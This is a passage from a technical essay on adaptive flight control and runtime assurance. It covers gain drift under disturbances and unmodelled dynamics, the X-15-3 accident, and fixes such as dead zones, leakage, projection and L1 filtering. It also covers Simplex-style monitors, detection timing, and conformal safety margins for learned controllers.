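If the ailerons responded instantly, the drift could continue forever and tracking would only improve. If they respond 0.05 seconds late, each correction is based on an old measurement, and a strong enough correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove. This plant's loop becomes unstable when the gain times the delay exceeds π/2, which means a gain of about 31. The gain reaches that value after nearly three hours, when the error is the smallest of the whole run. The aircraft then starts to rock about five times a second. The rocking makes x² large, which raises the gain faster, and the update rule k' = γx² can never lower it.

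The proof fails because the disturbance adds a term to the rate of change of V, the quantity that was supposed never to rise:

V' = −k*x² + dx.

This is positive when x is between 0 and d/k*. Since x is about d/k, it stays in that range once k exceeds k*, so the guarantee is missing when tracking looks good.

The time to instability is proportional to 1/(γd²), so a disturbance one-tenth as large takes 100 times as long to cause instability, or about 12 days, which is too long for any ordinary flight test to reveal it.

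### The counterexamples of Rohrs and colleagues

A delay is one example of unmodelled dynamics, meaning behaviour of the plant that the design model leaves out. Others include flexing structures and actuator lag. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how little of it an adaptive controller needs to fail. Their plant looked like a simple first-order lag, with one extra, heavily damped mode that the design ignored:

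2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

Here s is the variable engineers use to describe how a system responds at different frequencies. The second factor has almost no effect on slow signals, but at 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second) the two factors together delay a signal by half a cycle. A correction at that frequency arrives with its sign reversed and reinforces the error. The stability proofs then available required a lag of no more than a quarter of a cycle at any frequency. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that even small neglected time constants can violate this condition.

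The controller adjusted two gains, one on the command and one on the measured output. Every run started from gains that a linear analysis predicted to be stable.

| Command | Disturbance at the output | Length of run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | 20 s | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | 20 s | No instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 s | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 s | Drift, then unstable |
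| 0 | 3.0 | 1,120 s | Drift, then unstable |

The first two runs suggest a simple precaution of keeping fast signals out of the command. The last two are more worrying, because a designer cannot choose the disturbances. In those runs, the output appeared to settle while the gain on the measured output kept changing.

Permissive adaptation becomes unstable because the adaptation law multiplies the error by another measured signal and adds up the results over time. If the error is a·sin(ωt + φ) and the other signal contains c·sin ωt, their product averages ½ac·cos φ, so after time t the gain has changed by about ½act·cos φ, which grows without limit. A sinusoidal disturbance enters both signals, so it can produce this drift at any frequency. Rohrs and colleagues also found that the time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance remaining at the output, as in the roll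 example, so filtering the disturbance delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

Learning more slowly doesn't fully solve the problem either. Kokotovic and colleagues list instability of slow adaptation as a phenomenon in its own right.

In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström gave another explanation. A constant command can identify only one parameter, but this controller adjusted two, so many pairs of gains fitted the data equally well. These pairs lay along a line, and disturbances pushed the gains along it. Åström reported that a sinusoidal command removes the problem if it is strong and slow enough. When the command cannot meet these conditions, he suggested adding a test signal or switching adaptation off.

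The two accounts are compatible but lead to different levels of confidence. Rohrs and colleagues note that some destabilising inputs satisfied the usual definition of persistent excitation. Stability required strong excitation at low frequencies, and even then the controller might tolerate only a tiny modelling error. They concluded that engineers should use the existing algorithms only with a known stable backup controller or another "safety net".

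### Bursting

Drift doesn't always end in permanent failure. Some adaptive controllers drift, oscillate briefly, recover and start drifting again, a pattern called bursting.

Suppose the water heater's controller computes its gains from estimates of a (heat carried away by the inflow) and b (warming per kilowatt). During steady running, the data determine only the ratio b/a, so small disturbances can push both estimates down together without increasing the prediction error. As the estimate of b falls, the controller raises its gains to compensate for what appears to be a weak heating element. Eventually the gains are too high for the real heater and the temperature starts to swing.

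The swing supplies the missing excitation. Power and temperature now vary enough that a and b can be distinguished from the data, and the estimates return to roughly the right values. The oscillation then dies out, which removes the excitation, and the drift resumes. A long record may show excellent average control with a few unexplained disturbances. A water heater may only overshoot during one of these bursts, while an aircraft could exceed its structural limits.

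### The X-15 accident of 15 November 1967

Two of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft used fixed-gain stability systems. The third, the X-15-3, flew 65 times with the Honeywell MH-96 adaptive controller. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), the aircraft's last flight ended in the only fatal aerospace accident involving a crewed vehicle with adaptive flight control.

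The MH-96 used a different adaptation law from the one discussed so far. A reference model turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation, and the controller multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates by a variable gain. A component called the gain changer raised that gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. This was a very pure form of permissive adaptation because the gain rose by default until a sign of instability appeared.

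The approach had advantages. Control surfaces have almost no effect in the thin air at high altitude, but they quickly become effective again on the way down. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) judged the adaptive aircraft superior to the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, because its higher gain damped unwanted motion earlier in the descent. Designers also did not need accurate aerodynamic data beforehand.

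But the gain changer depended on one signal, and NASA describes several ways in which that signal led to the wrong gain. The mechanical linkages had slack, so an excessive gain might produce no oscillation until a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack. During descent, the gain could stay at its maximum while the thickening air made that maximum too high. Electrical noise and turbulence caused the opposite error, because the gain changer responded to them as if they were instability and cut the gain when the pilot needed it.

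Large commands could also saturate the electronics, which kept the gain changer from detecting the oscillation. The gain then rose above its safe value, and the oscillation grew until the control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed, where it sustained itself. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so saturation in one axis could remove control of the other. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

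The accident began with a different fault. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reports that an experimental probe in the right wingtip pod began to arc one minute after release, at about 90,000 feet. Nobody had required environmental tests of the probe before it was installed. The electrical disturbance lasted almost three minutes and affected the flight computer, the controls and the data sent to the ground.

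The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported warning lights for the computer and instruments. He continued with a crowded schedule of experiments. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the aircraft banked further than intended and began to drift in heading. His main attitude display had two modes, and he had switched it to the less familiar one. When he later took manual control of the small rockets that turned the aircraft in thin air, his inputs fitted the display's usual mode instead. Ground controllers had no heading display and told him he was in "real good shape" about half a minute before he reported a spin.

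Adams recovered from the spin after three turns, and the aircraft entered an inverted dive at about 45 degrees. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that swung the control surfaces through their full range as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

Investigators have differed on how much to blame adaptation. The original Air Force–NASA accident board emphasised distraction, misread instruments and possible vertigo, along with the electrical disturbance. Its two main recommendations, a heading display for ground controllers and medical screening of pilots for vertigo, did not concern the gain changer.

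Barshi and colleagues place more of the responsibility on the untested probe, the aircraft's design and ground control's failure to act on clear signs of trouble. They list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate as a contributing factor. They conclude that this oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that switching the MH-96 off when Adams took manual control would probably have prevented this. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise stress how the electrical, control and instrument failures shaped the pilot's decisions.

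Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, ask how the controller "might have led" to the crash. Their earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describes their simulation of the flight in detail. They modeled the MH-96 controller from published descriptions and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, left its flight path near the top of the climb and spun, and the controller's gain entered a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

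When Dydek and colleagues simulated the same fault with a modern adaptive controller, the aircraft completed the flight. This controller accounts for the actuators' limits and subtracts the error caused by reaching them, so it does not learn from commands the surfaces could not follow. In the conference paper, Dydek and colleagues also claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. One simulated fault, chosen to resemble the accident, cannot support that claim. The simulation also leaves out the pilot's confusion over his instruments, which a better gain law would not have removed.

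The evidence best supports the view that adaptation took away Adams's last chance to survive the accident, though it did not start it. After the spin he still had altitude and speed, but the controller's gain was wrong for the air he was entering.

### Dead zones

Engineers have since developed several repairs for drift. The simplest is a dead zone, which stops learning when the error is small:

k' = γx² if |x| > δ, and k' = 0 otherwise.

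In the roll example the error is about 1/k. With δ = 0.1, the gain stops at 10 after five or six minutes, well below the unstable value of 31. However, an error of up to 0.1 remains permanently, even if a higher gain could safely have reduced it.

The designer must also know roughly how large the disturbances will be. If d rises from 1 to 4, the error doesn't fall to 0.1 until the gain reaches 40. The loop becomes unstable before the gain gets that high, after about 11 minutes. A wider dead zone would prevent this, but it would also keep the controller from adapting to small faults.

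A dead zone is a simple gate because it holds the parameters fixed until the error exceeds what ordinary disturbances could explain. It is a weak gate because it checks only whether there is something to learn, not whether the new gain is safe. A large gust passes the test as easily as a damaged wing does. Åström's rule for switching off adaptation, "don't fit a model to bad data", has the same purpose but tests for excitation instead of the size of the error.

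### Leakage

Leakage, also called σ-modification, keeps adaptation running but constantly pulls the gain back:

k' = γx² − σk.

The gain stops drifting when leakage lowers it as fast as the disturbance raises it, at k = (γd²/σ)^(1/3). With σ = 0.001 and the other numbers as before, the gain again settles at 10. Unlike a dead zone, leakage can reduce a gain that has already grown too large. The gain also grows less under a larger disturbance than it would with a dead zone. A d of 4 gives a gain of about 25, still below 31.

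Leakage keeps pulling on the gain even when the gain is correct. In the earlier example of the damaged aircraft, the plant is x' = x + u, and any gain below 1 leaves it unstable. With γ = 1 and no leakage, the gain settled at about 2.4 after a gust. With leakage, the gain starts to fall as soon as the roll dies out, and after about 15 minutes it drops below 1. The roll then returns and grows until it pushes the gain up again. This is a form of bursting caused by leakage, which was meant as a repair.

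The only equilibrium in this example is a gain of exactly 1 and a roll rate of about 0.03 degrees per second. The aircraft then stays at the edge of stability, and its small permanent roll rate keeps the gain from falling further. A designer can instead use the leakage term −σ(k − k₀), which pulls the gain towards a trusted value k₀. This works well if k₀ suits the damaged aircraft, but the controller was made adaptive because nobody knew which gain would suit it.

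### Projection

Projection lets the gain adapt freely inside a chosen range and stops it at the boundary. For an upper limit k_max, the law is

k' = γx² if k < k_max, and k' = 0 if k = k_max.

The gain can still move back inside the range if the adaptation law decreases it, though this never happens in the roll example because x² cannot be negative. With k_max = 20, the gain stops drifting after about 44 minutes, well below 31. Projection does not worsen tracking while the right gain lies inside the range, which makes it less intrusive than leakage.

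How well this works depends on the range. If a fault requires a gain of 25 and the limit is 20, the controller cannot fully compensate. If wear doubles the actuator delay to 0.1 seconds, the gain at which the system becomes unstable falls to about 16, so a limit of 20 that was originally safe no longer protects the aircraft. In Crespo and colleagues' study, a simulated airliner became unstable after losing an aileron even though its controller used projection. Combinations of gains can also be dangerous even when each individual value is acceptable.

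The theory has improved since 1985. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that a smooth form of projection can make adaptive control robust to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states the controller can measure. While a parameter is on the projection boundary, the system behaves like a linear one, so ordinary linear analysis applies. Unlike earlier results, this one does not restrict the plant's starting conditions, but it still requires a suitable boundary chosen from prior knowledge of the plant.

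### Filtering in L1 adaptive control

A further option is to let the controller learn quickly but keep rapid changes away from the actuators. L1 adaptive control, which Cao and Hovakimyan introduced in 2006, does this with a low-pass filter, which passes slow signals and weakens fast ones. In the simplest version, the command to the actuators follows

u' = −c(u + kx),

where c sets the filter's bandwidth, the range of frequencies that it lets through. With a very large c, u follows −kx almost exactly and the design becomes ordinary model-reference control. With a smaller c, the actuators receive a smoothed version.

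Choosing c involves a compromise. A narrow filter corrects disturbances slowly and may fail to stabilise an unstable plant. *A fuzzy logic feedback filter design tuned with PSO* (2018) notes that a wider filter reduces the robustness margin, so the designer may have to accept a slower response to restore it.

Supporters argue that the filter separates fast adaptation from robustness, two aims that used to conflict. In a lecture, Hovakimyan lists "Separation between Adaptation and Robustness" among the method's main themes. The designer can make learning very fast, which tightens the theoretical limits on error during sudden changes, while the filter protects the actuators from the resulting high-frequency activity.

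Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, argue that the filter makes the learning irrelevant. The algebra is short for the one-gain aircraft. Since x' = ax + u and k* = a + a_m, the plant equation gives u + k*x = x' + a_m·x. Substituting this into the filtered control law gives

u' = −c(x' + a_m·x) − c(k − k*)x.

The first part is a PI (proportional-integral) controller with fixed gains c and c·a_m. It does not contain the unknown a, so an engineer could build it without any learning. Only the second part depends on the estimate k, and Ortega and Panteley prove that this part fades to zero if the system's signals stay bounded. They also prove that if the fixed PI controller fails to stabilise the plant, adding the L1 learning will not stabilise it either.

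With c = 5 and a_m = 2, for example, the fixed part stabilises the aircraft for every a below 5, including the healthy value of −2 and the damaged value of 1. Its integral term would also cancel the constant push in the drift example without any gain drifting, and it gives the healthy and damaged aircraft the same steady response to a pilot's command. This weakens the earlier argument against fixed control, which was based on a proportional gain alone.

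*When is a Parameterized Controller Suitable for Adaptive Control?* (Ortega and Panteley, 2014) extends the argument to standard model-reference controllers with a filter at the plant's input. Hovakimyan and three co-authors had themselves written in 2011 that L1 controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller". But they maintained that the two architectures differ, because the non-adaptive controller must explicitly invert the desired dynamics, while the L1 estimator approximates that inverse as it runs.

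Other defenders have focused on robustness and numerical problems. *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018) replies that one critique misplaces the filter and so reaches the wrong conclusion about robustness. It also argues that engineers can manage the numerical difficulties of very fast learning. Ortega and Panteley object that the favourable limits on prediction error assume the internal predictor starts in exactly the same state as the plant. The equation above still contains the fixed PI controller under all of these arguments.

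L1 may still be useful despite this equivalence, because the proof that the learning term fades assumes a linear plant with constant parameters, and a fault changes the parameters suddenly. Learning might help in the seconds after a fault, when help matters most. To find out, engineers would need to compare L1 with its equivalent PI controller on the same faults. Allard and colleagues' robot trials, in which L1 mostly did worse than fixed gains, come fairly close to this comparison, though L1's tuning may partly explain the result. If the fixed part provides most of the control, engineers can examine much of an L1 controller with ordinary linear methods before flight, but they should also credit much of its success to fixed feedback.

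## Detecting harm and falling back in time

Dead zones, leakage, projection and filters all restrain an adaptation law from within, and each relies on a number the designer chose before the fault. Rohrs and colleagues also wanted a backup controller, known to be stable, outside the law. A backup helps only if it takes over while it can still recover the plant, so this half of a permissive design depends mostly on timing.

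### The Simplex architecture

The standard arrangement, the Simplex architecture, pairs an untrusted controller with a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor, called the decision module, that tracks the plant's state and switches to the fallback if the untrusted controller could soon break a safety limit. The safety proof covers only the monitor and the fallback, so it stays valid while the untrusted controller keeps learning.

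One such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, is already in service on the F-35 fighter. It takes control to prevent the aircraft from hitting the ground, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits it with saving lives and aircraft. Its untrusted controller is usually a human pilot.

The monitor has to act well before the plant reaches a limit, while the fallback controller can still keep the plant safe. The states from which the fallback controller can do this form the recoverable set. For example, a robot with a top speed of 2 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 1 metre to stop from full speed. If it is driving at full speed towards a wall 0.9 metres away, it is still in the safe set because it has touched nothing, but it has left the recoverable set because braking can no longer prevent the collision.

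*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common switching rule that shrinks the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one time step. The monitor switches when the state leaves this smaller set. If the robot's monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the robot can cover 0.2 metres between checks, so braking starts at 1.2 metres.

The hard part is working out the recoverable set, which engineers usually underestimate to be safe. If they can prove only 1 m/s² of braking, perhaps because the floor may be wet, the monitor takes over at 2.2 metres even on a dry floor. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this underestimate by computing regions for different conditions in advance, then assembling one that fits the current conditions as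 the robot runs. Their monitor can also choose among several fallback controllers. On a physical wheeled robot, it shielded a controller that had learned by imitation. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, also prove how quickly the fallback works. They compute a tube of states around the fallback's planned path. If the switch happens at time τ anywhere inside the tube, the distance d from the path satisfies

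d(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t−τ))·d(τ),

where γ is a proven rate and d is a distance suited to the plant's dynamics. With γ = 1 per second, the bound falls by 63% in the first second. The untrusted controller runs unaltered until shortly before the last moment at which a switch is certified to work. In tests on a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain, the method repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive line at the limits of its handling.

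Mehmood and colleagues do not require the fallback controller to be verified in advance. At each step, the fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the untrusted controller's next command and ends in a permanently safe state, such as parked at the roadside. The monitor simulates the sequence and stores it if it is safe. If the check fails or runs out of time, the monitor continues the last stored sequence. In simulations of F-16s crossing a circle, neural-network controllers alone caused a collision, while the full architecture kept 15 aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

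All of these methods need a reasonably accurate model of the plant, and a fault can make the model wrong. Suppose the ailerons in the one-gain aircraft, x' = ax + u, can change the roll rate by at most 3 degrees per second every second. In the healthy aircraft, with a = −2, any roll dies out, so every roll rate is recoverable. After the fault that changes a to 1, the ailerons can overcome the roll only while x is below 3. Worse damage, with a = 1.5, lowers that limit to 2. The fault that makes adaptation useful also shrinks the recoverable set, so a monitor that still uses the healthy model may switch too late or not at all.

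*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that most work on Simplex assumes the underlying operating system will run the monitor and the fallback correctly. An operating system crash can disable both.

### How much time a fault leaves

Many faults grow exponentially at first, as e^(λt). If the alarm sounds at level x_a and the fallback controller can recover the plant from levels up to x_r, the time between them is

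T = ln(x_r/x_a)/λ.

With λ = 2 per second and x_r four times x_a, T is ln 4/2, or about 0.69 seconds. Everything from the crossing of the alarm level to the fallback's first effect on the plant must fit into that time. A plausible worst case, with invented numbers, looks like this:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Sensor filtering | 0.10 s |
| Three readings in a row above the alarm level, 0.1 s apart | 0.30 s |
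| Decision and handover | 0.05 s |
| Actuator response | 0.15 s |
| Total | 0.60 s |

This leaves 0.09 seconds to spare. Requiring five readings instead of three would reduce false alarms, but the total would rise to 0.80 seconds, and the fault would grow almost fivefold in that time. Halving the alarm level would gain only 0.35 seconds and bring the alarm closer to ordinary noise. If the fault grows twice as fast, T falls to 0.35 seconds, and nobody can measure λ in advance for an unforeseen fault.

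The recovery itself can take longer than T, because the definition of x_r already allows for it. The time limit used for cars includes the recovery. According to *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023), the ISO 26262 standard defines a fault tolerant time interval in which the system must detect the fault, react and return to a safe state before the hazard occurs.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) gives the same condition for learned controllers in mobile-phone networks, using three nested sets. The trigger set lies inside the recoverable set, which lies inside the safe set, and the monitor trips when the state leaves the trigger set. The state must still be recoverable at the end of the total delay, however far it might move in that time. The delay includes the time an estimator spends collecting measurements. Tuning the monitor for fewer false alarms enlarges the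 trigger set, which leaves less margin for movement during the delay.

Checking also competes with control for computing time. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) requires that decision, assurance and enforcement all finish within one control period, so a fast loop may have time for only a few checks. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) proposes doing part of the work offline by converting the distance from a safety limit into a deadline, so that the scheduler needs no plant model while the system runs.

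### Late alarms and false alarms

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the plant breaks a limit, which is too late. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) proposes a monitor that estimates the time left before a violation and warns when that time falls below a threshold.

Such a monitor has to predict far enough ahead. In the driving benchmark of *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), monitors that predicted only one or two steps ahead often triggered the fallback, but too late to keep the mission achievable. With longer horizons, the rate of false rejections on fault-free runs rose from 1% at one step to 11% at six, then fell to 2% at eight. The mission success rates are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests very few runs, so the results illustrate the trade-off but are weak evidence for which horizon is best.

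*RESCUE* (2026) tests monitors on robots whose controllers turn camera images and instructions into movements. It compares the time of each alarm with the last checkpoint at which an intervention could still have worked. In one test condition, every real monitor raised its alarm after that checkpoint in more than half of the runs that had both an alarm and such a checkpoint. The monitors were not necessarily slow, because the chance to intervene often disappeared early in the run.

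Accuracy scores can hide late detection. All 262 failures in *RESCUE* ended at a 220-step time limit, so a monitor could score well just by recognising long runs. Correcting for length cut one monitor's detection score from 0.979 to 0.637, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Another monitor, tuned for a 5% false alarm rate, had a rate of 26.5% in testing.

A monitor that runs continuously also has many opportunities to raise a false alarm. *Anytime-valid* methods deal with this by keeping a running score of the evidence for a fault. The score starts at 1 and is not expected to rise while there is no fault, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α without a fault is at most α. Raising the alarm at a score of 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole run. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) adds a threshold that starts higher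 and falls towards the usual level, so that brief disturbances early in a run cause fewer alarms.

For a run of K steps, the threshold at step t is a^(K−t)/α, where the designer chooses a. With a = 1.01, K = 100 and α = 0.05, the threshold falls from 54 to 20 over the run. Real faults early in the run must also reach the higher threshold. If a fault doubles the score every 0.1 seconds, reaching it can take an extra 0.14 seconds, which is more than the 0.09 seconds left in the budget above.

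Faster detection does not help if the sensors are wrong. Suppose a water heater has two thermometers, one showing 70 °C and the other 95 °C, and one of them is faulty. The readings don't show which, so the monitor must either cut the power to a heater that may be safe or leave it on and risk scalding someone. A third, working thermometer would identify the faulty one. Al-Eryani generalizes this to an attacker who controls q measurement channels, proving that, ignoring noise, the monitor can guarantee safety only if it can still work out the safety-relevant quantities after any 2q channels are removed.

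The bound assumes that the attacker can choose any channels. In Al-Eryani's example network, three counters the attacker could not influence raised the tolerable number of corrupted channels from two to six. Even with trustworthy sensors, a tracking-error monitor can miss slow drift in the gains.

### Rejecting gains that would destabilise the plant

A monitor can also examine the learner's proposed gains before they act. In 2004, Ng and Kim, in *Stable adaptive control with online learning*, proposed a filter for any learning algorithm that controls a linear plant. It is a small gate inside an otherwise permissive design, since the learner may propose new gains at every time step. The plant is

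x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t),

where w is a disturbance, and the control law is u = Kx. Each step therefore multiplies the state by the matrix D = A + BK. If K never changes, the plant is stable when every eigenvalue of D is smaller than 1 in magnitude.

Ng and Kim show that accepting every K that passes this test can make the system unstable. In their example, one matrix has rows (0.9, 0) and (10, 0.9), and the other has rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9). Both have eigenvalues of 0.9, so either one alone is stable. If the controller alternates between them, a disturbance grows about a hundredfold every two steps. Each matrix enlarges some disturbances before shrinking them, and the next switch comes while the disturbance is still large.

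Their filter therefore tests products of the last N matrices. The largest singular value of each product, which is the most that the product can stretch any state, must be at most 1 − ε. The filter checks N − 1 past matrices followed by one use of the candidate, then N − 2 past matrices followed by two uses, and so on up to N uses. These checks cover any length of time the candidate might stay in use. If any check fails, the old gains remain.

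Ng and Kim prove that the state then stays bounded under bounded disturbances, whatever the learner proposes. In their experiment with the two matrices, the unfiltered state grew to about 10^100 within 100 steps. With N = 150 and ε = 0.1, the filter allowed a switch only about once every 140 steps, and the state stayed small.

However, a bounded state may still be far outside the safe set. The proof limits the state to c·N(1 + ψ)^N/ε, where c is the largest disturbance and ψ is a bound on the size of D. For these matrices ψ is at least 10, so the limit is more than 10^159 times the largest disturbance. The state stayed far below this limit in the experiment, but the theorem alone is too weak to establish safety.

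The filter also requires A and B to be known and constant. After the aircraft's fault, a filter that still used a = −2 would accept the old gain of 0 while the roll grew.

Ng and Kim's second example suits the method better. They model a Boeing 747 with fixed dynamics and sensors whose reliability varies. The learner estimates the sensor noise, and in one run its estimate of a variance became negative, which is impossible. The filter protects against errors like this in the learner, but not against changes in the plant.

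### Safety margins that widen after a miss

Instead of rejecting a controller, a monitor can make it keep further from the safety limits when its predictions prove unreliable. Online conformal prediction does this by adjusting a margin after each prediction. Let S be the size of the latest prediction error and q the current margin. A miss occurs when S is greater than q. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, give the update as

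q_new = q + η(m − α),

where m is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, η is a step size and α is the target miss rate. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a miss widens the margin by 0.095 and each success narrows it by 0.005. Nineteen successes cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 5%. This works for any sequence of bounded errors, even if the future doesn't resemble the past, which makes the method attractive for a controller that keeps changing.

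The rule narrows the margin until a miss occurs. Even if the true error is always exactly 0.5, the margin falls just below 0.5, fails to cover the error, widens and starts falling again. A controller running 20 times per second would miss about once a second. With α at one in a million, it would still miss about every 14 hours. A miss breaks a safety limit only if the plant is close to that limit at the time. But one such miss can destroy an aircraft, and widening the margin afterwards cannot undo that.

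The long-run rate also gives little information about when the misses occur. If errors can be as large as 1 and the margin starts at zero, the rule with η = 0.1 allows eleven misses in a row.

Changing the margin also changes the controller's actions, which in turn changes the errors that determine the margin. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses this problem in a related method by adding an allowance for how much a new policy can increase the error.

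Cherenson and Panagou adapt the online method to learning controllers that plan several steps ahead. Such a controller usually can't measure its model's error directly, because that would require the state's rate of change. Cherenson and Panagou instead run the model over a recent window and compare the predicted movement with the measured one. The score is the largest mismatch over any part of the window. A one-second prediction can't be checked until a second later, so they keep several margins and update them in turn. At 20 steps per second, they keep 20 margins and update each one once a second.

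The score measures accumulated error, but the controller needs a bound on the peak disturbance. Suppose the disturbance can change by at most L per second. A disturbance with peak d then takes at least d/L seconds to fade and adds at least d²/(2L) to the accumulated error. If the margin for accumulated error is q, the peak can be at most √(2Lq), provided the window is long enough. With L = 2 and q = 0.25, the peak is at most 1.

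Cherenson and Panagou prove that the margins cover whole prediction windows at the chosen long-run rate, and demonstrate the method on a simulated quadcopter in changing wind. Their safety result assumes that L is known and that a safe command always exists, however wide the margin becomes. The staggered updates are also slow. With η = 0.1, raising a margin from 0.2 to 1 takes nine misses and about nine seconds, compared with the 0.69 seconds in the fault example. A larger step would be faster but would also widen the margin more after harmless misses.

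Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, address another weakness, which they call "severity-blindness". The standard method makes the same correction after a near miss and a catastrophe. Their version adjusts δ, the fraction of past errors that the margin is allowed to leave uncovered, so a lower δ means a wider margin. The update is

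δ_new = δ + γ(α − L),

where γ is a step size and L now stands for a loss. L is 0 after a success and 1 after a harmless miss. If the miss comes with a broken limit, L is 1 + βc, where c rates the severity from 0 to 1 and β sets how much severity counts. The table shows the changes in δ for γ = α = 0.05 and β = 10.

| Outcome | Standard method | Cost-aware method |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.0025 | +0.0025 |
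| Harmless miss | −0.0475 | −0.0475 |
| Miss with a violation of severity 0.8 | −0.0475 | −0.4475 |

When δ starts at 0.05, the severe violation pushes it below zero, which sets the margin to its maximum for about 160 steps. Wu and colleagues prove bounds on the long-run frequency of violations and on their average cost, and report that both were lower than with the standard method in all their experiments.

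This is useful where a plant can tolerate occasional violations, such as a room that sometimes gets too warm. But it still responds only after the first severe violation. An average loss can hide a disaster just as an average miss rate can, because one crash in a million steps adds at most one-millionth to the average. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) combines the adaptive approach with learned safety filters, and a designer would need to consider the same limitation there.

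### Monitors that shut out a recovering controller

A monitor can also switch to the fallback too soon, and the harm then depends on how it returns control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes unlatched monitors, which return control as soon as the alarm condition clears, from latched monitors, which keep the fallback in place until a separate condition is met. Latching prevents rapid switching back and forth, but it can shut out a controller that was about to succeed.

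In the damaged aircraft example, the roll rate peaked at about 1.4 degrees per second with a learning rate of 1. If the alarm level is 1.2 degrees per second, the roll rate in the exact solution rises above it after 0.21 seconds and falls back below it after 1.04 seconds. A monitor that latched on the first breach would remove the controller 0.83 seconds before the controller would have brought the roll rate back below the alarm level.

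Spacecraft usually fall back to a safe mode that suspends normal work. JPL's *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments* notes that entering safe mode unnecessarily harms mission performance.

In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) tests a learned controller that infers actuator faults during a simulated flight. Within the range of faults used in training, it recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4% of those that changed its strength. A controller that ignored faults recovered from none, and the best classical adaptive method recovered from 55% of the changes in strength. With a reversed actuator, the first correction makes the error worse, so a brief breach may be part of a successful recovery.

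Shojaei found that a safety shield that latched into a safe hold could suppress even a capable controller. A recovery-deadline certificate instead gives the controller a limited time to recover, and the shield takes over if it has not recovered by then. Shojaei reports that with this certificate the controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught failures to recover.

The certificate uses split conformal prediction, which can turn past recovery times into a deadline. In the standard recipe, an engineer sorts n recovery times from shortest to longest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the deadline. With 199 recoveries and α = 0.05, the deadline is the 190th time. If a new recovery comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, it has at most a 5% chance of taking longer than that.

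That calculation limits wrong interruptions, but it doesn't show that the fallback can still recover the plant after the wait. In the damaged aircraft, the fallback can recover from roll rates below 3. If learning fails and the gain stays at 0, the roll rate takes ln(3/1.2), or 0.92 seconds, to grow from the alarm level to that limit. When learning succeeds, recovery takes 0.83 seconds, so a deadline that allows for it leaves only 0.09 seconds to hand over control. If the handover and actuator response take 0.20 seconds, as in the earlier budget, no deadline can both allow this recovery and protect against failed learning.

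The assumption about the distribution is also fragile. On faults outside the training range, a retrained version of Shojaei's controller recovered only 57% to 67% of the time, and training it on four times as much data from familiar conditions made it worse. A deadline based on familiar faults may be wrong for unfamiliar ones, where adaptation is needed most.

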